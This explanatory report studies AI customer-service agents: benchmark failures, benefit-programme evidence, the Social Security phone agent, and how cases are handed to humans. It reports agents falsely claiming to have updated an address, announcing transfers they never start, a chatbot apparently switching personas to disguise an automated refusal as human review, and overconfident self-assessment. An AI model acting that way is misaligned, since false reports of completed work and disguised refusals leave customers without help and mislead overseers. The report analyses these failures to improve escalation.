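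### Checking who is calling

AI agents do much worse on phone calls than in text. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) ran 278 service tasks as calls from simulated customers with synthetic voices. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% when callers had American accents and clean audio, and 26% to 38% when the calls included other accents, background noise and interruptions.

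Identity checks were the main bottleneck. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and without the right account they could do nothing else. On the retail tasks, switching to a range of accents cut completion from 48% to 30% for xAI's agent and from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's, but only from 45% to 44% for Google's. These figures are rough because the voices were synthetic. They may also overstate how well the agents would do with real callers, because real speech can be much harder to recognise. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper got 3.7% of words wrong in synthetic children's speech and 21.7% in recordings of real children.

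Voice agents are improving quickly. Barres, one of the researchers behind the benchmark, wrote in May 2026 that in about eight months voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that answer without first reasoning through the problem. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for newer voice agents in six languages. The best of them, xAI's Grok, completed 75% of tasks on average, but its calls lasted nearly 25 minutes, about twice as long as the others'. Across all the agents, completion rates in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within about three percentage points of the English rate. The rate was 8.4 points lower than English in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean.

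The agents did worse in Korean and Mandarin largely because of the identity check. OpenAI's and Google's agents found the right account in 81% to 85% of English calls, but in 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls and 26% to 56% of Korean ones. In both languages the family name comes first, and the agents often swapped the first and family names when searching. If a customer called Kim Minji rings her phone company, the agent may look for someone with the first name Kim, find nobody, and ask her to repeat her name. She gives the same answer, and the search is likely to fail again.

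Fixing this fault for one group can hurt another. When the researchers stored customers' names in their original script instead of Roman letters, one OpenAI agent completed 17 percentage points more of the Mandarin tasks and 27 points fewer of the Hindi ones. Each comparison used only 30 tasks, so the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable.

### Applying the rules and making the change

An agent that has found the account still has to work out what the rules allow. The policies in the original τ-bench are short enough to give to the model in full, but real organisations have far more rules. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated banking service with roughly 700 interlinked documents. The best model completed about 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt, and reliability fell sharply over repeated attempts.

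*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports that the best score was only 39.69% even when researchers gave the models the relevant documents. Sierra has since tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and says there is still room to improve by about 63 percentage points, which puts the best score near 37%. A customer whose case depends on an exception buried in one of those documents is much worse off than one who wants a standard refund.

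Next the agent has to use its tools. In the τ-Multilingual tests, agents made tool errors, such as entering the wrong details, in about half of English calls and 85% of Korean ones. They recovered from many of these errors. Grok, for example, made at least one in 51% of its calls but failed only 25% of its tasks.

In the τ-Voice calls, agents also sometimes completed one part of a request and left out the rest. This fits Deutsche Telekom's experience that calls combining several problems are the hardest to automate.

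### Saying it is done when it is not

In one τ-Voice call, the agent told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having used the tool that changes addresses. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and traced 12 to the agent making something up, 26 to transcription errors, and 29 to faulty reasoning by the agent.

False reports are less common than those other errors, but they are particularly harmful because the caller has no reason to suspect them. A caller whose name the agent keeps mishearing knows the call is going badly and can ask for a person, but one who is told that her address is up to date has no reason to ask. She hangs up without reaching a person, which raises the company's containment rate, and her parcel goes to her old flat. The benchmark catches the error by checking the database, which she cannot see. A written confirmation drawn from the database,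 rather than from the agent's account of the call, would give her a chance to catch it too.

An agent can also promise a transfer to staff that then fails, which leaves the caller without the agent or a person.

### Why an average hides persistent failure

Suppose a million people use a service and the agent fails 3% of them on the first try. If the failures are independent, such as those caused by random noise on a phone line, 30,000 people have to try again, 900 of them fail a second time, and 27 fail a third. If the agent fails the same 3% of people every time, all 30,000 are still without the service after three tries, and a fourth won't help them. The agent's first-try success rate is 97% in both cases.

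Most real services probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10,000 people always fail and the other 20,000 first-time failures are bad luck. The people who always fail are only a third of the first-time failures, but after three tries they are almost all of the roughly 10,008 people still stuck.

Some evidence suggests that failures do repeat. In the simulated version of the Oxford experiment, Bean and colleagues ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right course of action either every time or never.

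In principle, an organisation could spot the problem by counting failed contacts. If all 30,000 people in the persistent case try three times, they produce 90,000 failures, compared with 30,927 in the independent case. But many people will give up after the first call, adding only one failure to the record, or none if the organisation looks only at its containment rate. Testing the agent separately for different groups of users does not depend on people trying again.

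### Who is likely to fail every time

Severe dysarthria is the clearest cause of persistent failure, because the person's speech will be just as hard to recognise on a later call, and speech recognition error rates are high enough to block almost any request by phone. Typed chat would remove that barrier for some of these people, but not for those whose condition also makes typing difficult.

The evidence is also fairly strong that agents fail people whose names don't fit the way the system searches for them. The Korean and Mandarin results identify a specific cause, although they come from simulated calls. Agents probably also fail people with unusual or complicated cases, since they fail some tasks far more consistently than others. Anyone can have such a case, however fluent or confident they are, and an agent that handles a person's request easily one month may be unable to handle their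 next one.

The studies show that people with weaker English or less schooling get worse answers on average, but they don't show that the same people fail repeatedly. Someone who leaves out an important fact might mention it on the second call, or might leave it out again because nobody has explained that it matters.

The best speech recognisers now handle accents well on clear English recordings, but voice agents differ. The same accents that barely affected Google's agent reduced the number of tasks xAI's agent completed by more than a third. Whether a caller with an accent can use a service may therefore depend on which supplier the company chose, and the caller has no say in that choice.

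The evidence on stuttering and old age is thin. A person who stutters has the same speech pattern on every call, so persistent failure is plausible, but the studies of agents completing service tasks do not report results for people who stutter. The English recordings of people over 50 show little sign of a problem, but they can't show whether the very old have one. None of the studies described here followed the same people through repeated calls to a working service, so they can't show how many of the 3% in the example would be the same people each time.

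## What happened when services closed their other channels

Researchers have come closer to following the same people over time in American benefit programmes, where official records show who kept or lost their payments after a staffed channel closed. Most of this evidence predates AI agents and concerns call centres, websites and office closures. It can show what people lose when a caseworker or a service counter is removed, but not how well an AI agent would have replaced either.

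### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

Until 2007, Indiana families applying for food, cash or medical assistance met in person with a caseworker at the county welfare office, who guided them through the application. Governor Mitch Daniels complained of errors, fraud and poor service. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications through a website and call centres, but kept the final decision on eligibility. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the call centres.

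*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes what went wrong, drawing on court papers and Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. People who got through spoke to a different operator each time and no longer had a single caseworker responsible for them. They had to resubmit documents that the state had held only on paper, and one missing document was enough for a denial. By early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the denial notice did not specify the mistake.

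One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but still lost her Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and then her food benefits. Her story comes from the state's lawsuit against IBM, so the state had reason to pick the worst cases.

The new system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008, and then the state stopped the rollout because of these problems. Wu and Meyer used the other 33 counties as a comparison group, leaving out the two most populous because they considered them too unlike the rest. Using records on nearly 3 million recipients, they measured how enrolment changed in the automated counties and subtracted the change in the comparison counties. This method assumes that, without automation, enrolment in both groups would have followed the same trend,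 as their food-assistance caseloads had for the previous 18 years.

| Programme | How often people renew | Fall in enrolment after one year | Gap four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash assistance (TANF) | Every 6 months | 24% | None |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% | 2% |

Enrolment fell furthest in cash assistance, the programme with the most frequent renewals. To check whether this was only because its recipients were worse off to begin with and coped less well, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits just before the change. Over the next three years, automation cut this group's enrolment in cash assistance by 11.5% and in food assistance by 4.2%, and left their Medicaid enrolment almost unchanged. Because these were the same people, the renewal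 process itself must explain most of the difference.

The Medicaid result is the least certain of the three. It stops being statistically significant once Wu and Meyer account for groups of counties joining at the same time. In December 2009 Indiana ended the contract, moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, and gave people more chances to meet a caseworker.

### Arkansas asks for monthly reports online

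In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 to work 20 hours a week, take part in approved community activities or qualify for an exemption. They had to report to the state every month, at first only through a website, and those who failed to report for three months lost their coverage. A federal judge put the policy on hold in April 2019. Sommers, Chen and colleagues report in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* that 18,000 adults had lost coverage by then.

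*Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by the same group, compared Arkansans in the affected age range with people the policy did not cover, including low-income adults in other states, over the policy's first year. More than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt, according to a passage quoted in AJMC's *Study Finds No Change in Employment After Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements*. The policy also did not increase employment. Employment fell from 42.4% to 38.9% in the affected group and by a similar amount in the comparison groups, according to the Commonwealth Fund's summary of the study.

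Most of the people who lost coverage in Arkansas probably lost it because of the reporting requirement. Fewer than half of those told to report did so regularly. Among those who did not, 32.3% said they had no internet access, 17.8% said the process was confusing, and 40.4% wrongly believed that they did not meet the requirements, according to Community Catalyst's *Study Confirms Work Reporting Requirements in Arkansas Don’t Work*. Community Catalyst is a health advocacy group that opposes such requirements, but the figures come from the study it describes. A third of the people surveyed in the affected age group had heard nothing about the policy.

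Arkansas introduced the requirement and the website together, so the study cannot separate their effects. A staffed phone line would have helped people without internet access, but not people who did not know they had to report.

### Social Security closes offices

The third study isolates the effect of losing a counter much better, because the rules for getting the benefit did not change. The US Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits, and its field offices help people apply. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compares disability claims in areas where an office had closed with claims in areas whose offices closed later. After a closure, people could still apply online, by phone or at another office.

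In the areas around a closed office, applications for disability benefits fell by 10% and the number of people receiving them fell by 16%. These declines lasted, and they were largest among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions.

Deshpande and Li attribute more of the effect to crowding at the neighbouring offices that stayed open than to the longer journey. An early draft of their paper, Deshpande and Li (2017), found that awards also dropped by 10% around those offices. An agency that estimates the harm of a closure from the number of people who used the closed office will therefore miss many of those affected.

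### Do closures remove weak claims?

Some economists defend burdens of this kind. They argue that people who badly need a benefit will spend an afternoon on hold to get it, while those who could manage without it will give up, so a little inconvenience directs money to those who need it most. Others reply that the people in greatest need are often the least able to deal with forms, deadlines and phone queues, so the inconvenience drives them away instead.

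The office closures offer a direct test of whether burdens mainly deter people with weak claims. Suppose 1,000 people near an office apply for benefits and 500 get them. After a closure, on Deshpande and Li's figures, 900 apply and 420 get them. If the 100 missing applicants had been typical, awards would have fallen by 50, and if most had weak claims, by fewer than 50. Awards fell by 80. Equitable Growth's *Who loses disability insurance when it’s harder to apply?* explains that this pattern suggests the people who stopped applying had better claims than average. Some of the 80 people who lost out may instead have applied without help and filled in the form badly. They would still have lost a benefit because the office closed, so this explanation does not support the defence of burdens either.

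The Arkansas results also count against the idea that burdens remove weak claims, since nearly everyone the policy targeted was entitled to stay covered.

Indiana's results are more mixed. Among people who newly joined food assistance in the automated counties, past incomes were 8.9% lower and disability rates 6.7% higher than expected from the comparison counties. The better-off were staying away, as defenders of burdens would expect. But the people leaving food assistance were also needier than usual, with incomes 7.9% lower and disability rates 5.1% higher. Wu and Meyer suggest that burdens drive out both the least needy and the neediest. The least needy mostly turn up at the first application, and people with serious difficulties make up a larger share of those who remain at renewal.

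This may explain why earlier studies of food assistance disagreed. Wu and Meyer cite one study in which application burdens improved targeting among new applicants, and another in which they worsened it among people renewing. It also means a programme's average can mislead. The people still receiving food assistance in Indiana's automated counties were slightly poorer on average than before, which looks like better targeting if no one checks who left.

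Defenders of burdens are therefore partly right about first applications, although a family slightly below the income limit is still entitled to help even if it is less needy. Their argument fails for renewals, because the people who face the burden have already proved that they qualify.

### Small burdens and missing people

Each of these burdens looks minor by itself, but together they can turn a modest difference in ability into a large difference in who keeps a benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that renewing a benefit takes five steps: opening the letter, getting through on the phone, finding a payslip, sending it in and attending an interview. If each step goes right 97% of the time, a family has an 86% chance of completing all five. If it has to renew twice a year, it has a 74% chance of still having the benefit at the end of the year. For someone who manages each step only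 90% of the time, perhaps because of poor eyesight or depression, the chance after two renewals is 35%.

The people who drop out are also hard to notice. Food-assistance rolls fell by 10% within six months in the first Indiana counties to switch. They fell by 3% or less in the counties that switched in 2008, because the recession was bringing new applicants to the programme. Medicaid rolls did not drop sharply in any county but grew more slowly. A manager in one of the later counties would have seen fairly steady numbers, and could have learned how many people were missing only by comparing them with other counties' numbers.

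Measuring speed can make the problem worse. Eubanks found that call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denying an application to make their work look more timely. The applicant then had to appeal or start again, which could take months.

### How much of this applies to AI agents

The percentages from these studies are poor forecasts of what will happen when an organisation replaces its staff with an AI agent. Indiana's system was unusually bad, and its callers had to wait for human operators, whereas an agent could have answered all of them at once. An agent that could finish the task could also relieve the crowding that caused most of the harm when Social Security offices closed. People can use a phone agent without the internet access that many Arkansans lacked, and an agent could call people to remind them of a deadline.

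Other parts of the evidence apply better to AI agents. An agent that applies a strict rule about documents will turn away the same people as an operator who applies it. Callers whom the agent repeatedly fails to help will all need the few remaining staff and will crowd them, as the displaced applicants crowded the neighbouring offices. Removing staff looks riskiest for renewals, because people who do nothing lose a benefit they already have.

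The evidence is weakest for shops, airlines and phone companies. Unhappy customers can often switch to a competitor, and few commercial services cut people off for not renewing their eligibility every six months.

### The Social Security phone agent

The closest current case is the Social Security Administration, which put an AI agent on its national phone line in April 2025. According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, former officials said the agency had tested the tool under the Biden administration and shelved it.

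The automated agent on the Social Security Administration (SSA) phone line asks callers how it can help and answers 74 frequently asked questions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). Other automated services on the line let people check a claim or order a replacement Medicare card at any hour. Callers can also ask for an employee by saying "agent" on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call them back.

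The agency publicises its average speed of answer, which fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes that September. The inspector general recalculated the figure and found it accurate. But the agency counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes, and about three-quarters of the callers who reach an employee do so through a callback.

In September 2025, people who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and people who took a callback waited 62. For four typical callers, three of whom choose a callback, the average speed of answer is under 5 minutes because it excludes the wait for a callback, but the average time to reach an employee is 51 minutes. The published average speed of answer was 7 minutes because it includes the time some people hold before they accept a callback. An earlier draft of the inspector general's report put the average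 total wait in 2025 at between 46 minutes and more than two hours, according to The New Republic's account of a Washington Post investigation. The published version leaves that measure out.

Waiting for a callback is easier than sitting on hold, so the agency has some reason to treat the two differently. The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that the agency had changed its measures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). But callbacks can fail. The system stops after three attempts, and the agency cancels any callbacks it has not made by the end of each day. The average also leaves out everyone who never got through. In the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, about 25 million of the roughly 94 million calls finished without any service.

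The agent does not seem to have caused the improvement in the summer of 2025. It had been running since April, and the average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes in June. In July the agency began moving about 1,000 field-office employees to the national line each day, and the average dropped to 7.5 minutes.

No one knows how often the agent solves a caller's problem, either. The agency surveys only people who spoke to an employee, and 87% of respondents said that their issue was resolved on first contact. For everyone else, the agency publishes a containment rate, the share of calls handled by automation. That share was 40% in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Older automation figures are even less reliable, because until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response as a separate call.

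AARP called Social Security's phone line about 25 times in late 2025 and described the results in *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. When asked how to estimate a benefit, the agent recommended the website, and when asked again, it explained how to apply online. On other calls it confused retirement benefits with a separate payment for people on very low incomes. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP that the agent had improved dramatically since its launch. But she said it still cut some clients off after treating their questions as answered, and that many clients with cognitive or mental health problems need a person's help to work out what to ask.

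AARP also spoke to Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town whose payments had stopped after she closed her bank account. She repeatedly rang both the local office and the national line but reached no one, and says a callback she requested never came. The website locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. The nearest office was a flight or a six-hour ferry ride away. A US senator's staff eventually fixed the problem.

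The service has improved a good deal since then. Figures that the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Collins cover October 2025 through April 2026 and the same months two years earlier. The national line received about 48 million calls in each period, but employees served 22.9 million callers in the later one, up from 16.3 million. Calls that ended without service fell from 25 million to 12 million. By July 2026 the average speed of answer was down to 0.6 minutes, according to a press release from the Social Security Administration (2026). The release compares that with 34 minutes in the 2024 fiscal year, but 34 was the average for only the first seven months. The agency's October announcement gives 28 minutes for the full year, and the improvement is still large against that figure.

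This is a measured success for a service that runs an agent alongside its staff. It provides little evidence about replacing staff with an agent, because 40% more people reached an employee on the national line.

Part of the gain came from reducing service at local offices. Employees there served 20% fewer callers than two years earlier, while automated services on the offices' own lines went from handling no calls to 5.7 million. Across both kinds of line, about 12% more callers reached an employee. Romig and O'Connor (2026) argue in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* that many of the reassigned staff had only a few hours' training and left other work undone. The agency had cut its workforce by 13% in a year.

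Callers to a local Social Security office may also reach a different one. Michigan Public's *Your call to a local Social Security office may be picked up* (2025) reported that staff there can sometimes see the case but cannot act on it. In *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a June 2026 survey of people who represent claimants, a respondent from Vermont wrote that waits may be shorter but "callers are not getting help once they get through". Representatives mostly see cases that have gone wrong, so the survey cannot show how common this problem is.

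Visits to the offices fell by 9% over the same two years, and online transactions rose by 37%. Many of the missing visitors probably got what they needed online. Some may have given up, as people did when offices closed, but the agency's totals don't distinguish between the two groups. Researchers could begin to tell them apart by comparing benefit awards in areas where visits fell sharply with awards in areas where they did not.

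## Handing a case from the agent to a person

Callers to Social Security can say "agent" and join a queue for an employee. Amy Pollick could not join such a queue at PayPal after hackers took $125 from her account in 2026. PayPal's assistant, which described itself as generative AI still in beta testing, told her it couldn't process her request and asked if she wanted to talk to a person. Each of the four times she typed "Yes", it repeated the question word for word. She wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no reply. After she had spent two weeks trying to get the money back, the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott contacted PayPal, which then phoned her, apologised and repaid her. Elliott describes the case in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*.

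A handoff has seven steps. Something triggers it, the system routes the case to a team, the user waits, the record moves to that team, an employee checks the user's identity, the employee decides the case, and somebody tells the user the result. Each step has a common way of failing.

### The seven steps

Pollick's handoff failed at the trigger, and Elliott does not explain why it never started. The usual fault at this stage is that the agent talks about a transfer without starting one. This can happen because most agents write a sentence and run a tool as separate operations. An agent can likewise tell a customer it has updated her address when it hasn't.

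*SCOPE* (2026), which describes a way to turn written policies into automatic checks, strictly defines a handoff. The agent must transfer the user to a live person, open a ticket that a person will handle, tell the user that a person will be in touch, or link directly to a live chat. A phone number or a link to a general support page doesn't count, and neither would Pollick's four offers. But the check covers only the agent's reply, so an agent that falsely announced a transfer would pass.

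Routing usually fails when the case goes to the wrong team, and the user waits in one queue and then has to join another. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built to sort customers' reports of stolen money. The agent asks questions until it can label the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. On about 3,000 simulated cases built from past phone calls, the best model sorted cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's specialists tested the agent, the gain was 16%.

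A person can also hand a case to an AI. Crescenta Valley Weekly's *PROBLEM SOLVED* answers another PayPal customer, who was stuck in a loop over charges that someone else had made. The columnist guesses that a person offered to escalate the dispute and then passed it to an AI, where it stalled.

The most common failure during the wait is that users lose their place because the call drops, the chat window times out, or the callback never comes. One of Elliott's readers complained that staff finish their shifts before they finish helping him, so he has to start again. Another reported spending five to ten minutes on prompts to reach a person and getting voicemail nine times out of ten.

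Users often reach a person without the record of their case. In *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) distinguish warm transfers, in which the first employee explains the case to the second before leaving the call, from cold transfers, in which the customer arrives without an introduction. Customers they surveyed preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait. In their model, they assume that chatbots can make only cold transfers.

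An agent built on a language model can write a summary for the employee, which provides part of what a warm transfer does. But the summary repeats anything the agent misunderstood. In NatWest's tests, specialists approved the agent's closing summaries more than 75% to 80% of the time, so up to 20% to 25% may have been inadequate. The employee therefore also needs the user's own words and a log of what the agent did.

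When staff take over a case, they tend to repeat every identity question the agent has already asked. The agent could instead pass on the result of a check it has completed. People it failed to identify need a different check, perhaps a question about past transactions, because the same check will fail again when an employee runs it. These people include the Korean callers whose first and family names the agent swapped, or a fraud victim whose account email address the thief has changed.

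The decision step fails when the employee can't change anything, or when there is no employee. *Bolt's ChatBot Runs Amok*, by the blogger That Privacy Guy, describes how a chatbot at Bolt, the ride-hailing and delivery company, acknowledged that an item was missing from a food order but twice refused a refund. According to this single account, the chatbot switched personas so that an automated refusal looked like a human review.

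Finally, somebody has to tell the user what happened. This step usually fails because nobody contacts the user or because the system marks an unresolved case as done. Pollick needed a message confirming that PayPal had returned $125 on a given date, with a reference number she could quote if the money did not appear.

### What should trigger a handoff

A handoff can start because the user asks for one, a rule requires one for that type of case, the agent's attempts have failed, or the agent is unsure.

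The simplest trigger for a handoff is a request from the user, because nobody has to judge how well the agent is doing. Software can usually recognise such a request. NatWest's agent hands over customers who want to end the chat or who show signs of being vulnerable. In tests, more than 90% of its handoffs were justified (precision), and it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed one (recall). The bank used a prepared set of trigger phrases for these tests, so real customers may be harder to understand. The handoff may also just direct the customer to a specialist team's phone line, which is better than a general number but leaves the customer to make the call. Relying on requests also doesn't help customers who don't know that something is wrong.

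A rule based on case type can transfer a case to a person before anything goes wrong. An airline could transfer every question about bereavement fares, a bank every report of theft, and a benefits office every claim in the last week before its deadline. Under such a rule, Pollick's first message would have started a transfer. But somebody has to think of the case type in advance, and the agent has to recognise it. Rosa, the cleaner with four days left to claim housing benefit, said only that she had lost her job and couldn't pay the rent. A deadline rule would have sent her to a person only if the agent had asked when the job ended.

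Handing a case to a person after a set number of failed attempts catches problems that nobody anticipated. The limit should be low. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, where 10,000 people always fail and another 20,000 fail the first time by chance, a second try has about a 65% chance of working, but a third has only about a 4% chance.

Many systems have no limit on how long they keep a customer from reaching a person. In Contact Center Pipeline's *Your Bot Just Became a Legal Problem*, Dhwani Soni of 8x8, which sells contact-centre software, describes automated phone systems that keep offering the same useless options. A customer can spend nine minutes on these options while the containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person, looks fine.

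Some of the best evidence on timing comes from Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. Alibaba randomly assigned some of them to handle every chat themselves and others to supervise an agent that took some of the routine chats. Supervisors could step in at any time, and monitoring software also handed them chats when it detected a frustrated customer or a problem beyond the agent's abilities. The table compares the agent's 11,069 chats with similar chats that workers handled alone.

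| What happened in the agent's chat | Chats | Length | Customers returning with the same problem within a week | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | 0.93 lower |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
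| No handoff | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Wang and colleagues report changes in length of 19%, 41%, 10% and 65%. These are differences in logarithms, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.

The top row shows that customers with technical problems who started with the agent did as well as those who had a person throughout, although it took longer. Frustrated customers did worse. Their handoffs tended to come late in the chat, and the workers who took over asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should step in earlier.

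That is plausible, but Alibaba did not assign the types of handoff at random. The software had picked out the frustrated customers in the agent's chats, while the comparison chats included calm ones, so some of the gap would have appeared no matter who handled the case. Supervisors may also have stepped into the chats they thought they could save. The bottom row is a reason to read ratings with caution, because customers rated the agent lower even though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

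### Learning to defer

The remaining trigger for a handoff is the agent's uncertainty. Researchers studied this as "learning to defer" before language-model agents existed. It means training a system to choose between answering and passing the case to a person.

An older approach, rejection learning, gave the system a fixed penalty each time it passed a case to a person, so it passed whenever its confidence fell below a set level. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argues that this ignores how good the person is. For example, a model that looks for melanoma might do badly on a type without pigment, and under rejection learning it would pass those cases to the doctor. The paper argues that the model should answer despite its doubt if the doctor is even worse at spotting that type, and pass more readily if the doctor knows an illness well. In experiments with partly simulated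 data, systems that learned to defer in this way were more accurate, and also fairer when the human decision-maker was biased.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine. They train a system to do this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The system learns to answer and to defer at the same time, so it can concentrate on cases the person finds hard. This training doesn't require an explanation of why the person does better, which might be because they have information the machine lacks.

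Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a charge each time the system asks the person, so the person's advantage has to be larger than the charge. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same principle to predicting numbers, where asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee.

### A decision rule

For a service agent, the principle becomes a rule in money. Hand off when

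(p_h − p_a) × L > h + w

Here p_h is the chance that the human gets the case right and p_a is the chance that the agent does. L is the loss if the case goes wrong, h is the cost of staff time, and w is the cost of the user's wait.

The rule comes from comparing two expected costs. If the agent keeps the case, the expected cost is (1 − p_a) × L. If a person takes it, the expected cost is (1 − p_h) × L + h + w. The agent should hand off the case when the second cost is lower, and rearranging that inequality gives the rule.

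Suppose a person gets 97% of cases right, the agent gets 90% right, and handing a case to a person costs $8 in staff time and waiting. When $20 is at stake, the person's extra accuracy is worth 0.07 × $20, or $1.40, so the agent should keep the case. When $2,000 is at stake, the extra accuracy is worth $140, so the case should go to a person. The extra accuracy is worth more than the $8 cost when more than about $114 is at stake.

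These numbers assume that the agent has a fair chance of succeeding. Pollick's assistant had already told her that it could not process her request, so p_a was close to zero and a handoff was worth about $121. If two failed attempts have lowered the agent's chance to 4%, even a $20 case should go to a person, because the handoff is worth 0.93 × $20, or $18.60.

### Do agents know when to escalate?

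The rule requires a value for p_a, and an agent's own estimate is often wrong. In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model made a prediction using a hint, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate to a human.

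DiSorbo and Ju treated the human's recorded choice as correct, which sets p_h to 1, and did not account for waiting. The rule then reduces to escalating when p_a, the model's probability of being right, is below 1 − h/L, where h is the cost of an escalation and L is the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

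The models escalated at very different levels of stated accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted this level. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how often its customers reach a person.

The models made much better choices when they were told how serious a mistake would be and given time to reason about it. With both, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. DiSorbo and Ju also trained another model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of the calculation. Its choices were almost perfect, even on film recommendations, which it had not seen in training. But when the researchers removed the hint about accuracy, the model had to estimate p_a itself, which it had not learned to do well,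 and only about 84% of its choices were right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the same weakness when they offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. All the models were overconfident, though their choices made sense given how likely they thought they were to succeed. Some, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, learned from their failures to turn down more contracts, and their profits rose. Others kept accepting contracts they could not complete.

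An agent's growing doubt during a task may not be a reliable signal for handing the case to a person. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks and asked the same models to estimate the chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks but, after reviewing the finished work, estimated an average 77% chance of success. The models' confidence usually fell partway through a task, but it fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A company that handed off cases when confidence fell would hand off many that were going well and miss others that were going badly.

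Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. A service could try having a second model look for mistakes before the agent tells a customer that a case is closed. But all of these results come from programming and prediction tasks, and from models that newer ones have since replaced, so they do not show how often the best customer-service agents of late 2026 misjudge themselves.

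The estimate is likely to be worst in unusual cases, because the agent has few similar cases to learn from. Suppose an agent gets 95% of ordinary refund requests right but only 35% of unusual ones, and one request in twelve is unusual. If it applies its overall average of 90% to an unusual $100 request, handing off looks worth $7, which is less than the $8 cost, so it keeps the case. Handing off is actually worth $62. The rule is therefore most likely to leave people with the agent when they most need a person.

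Some tests also discourage handoffs. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests service agents on emotional customers, lists transferring a user to a person without cause among the agent's possible faults. This is reasonable because needless transfers waste staff time, but developers who penalise them without also penalising missed transfers will end up with agents that fail to transfer people who need it. The customer-service test in *SCOPE* avoids this by checking whether a handoff was warranted and then whether one took place. The agent passes only if the two answers match.

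### Who pays for a mistake

The rule adds up everyone's costs, but the provider usually decides whether to hand off. The provider bears h, while the user bears w and most of L.

Suppose the $8 in the example consists of $6 of staff time and $2 of waiting, and the provider bears a tenth of any loss, perhaps through complaints and lost customers. A handoff is worthwhile overall when the potential loss exceeds about $114, but the provider itself gains only when it exceeds about $857. Between those amounts, the provider saves money by keeping the case with the agent, but its customers lose more than it saves. If the provider bears none of the loss, it never gains from a handoff, so it also has a motive to make reaching a person difficult.

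Suppliers' prices can shift this balance a little. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

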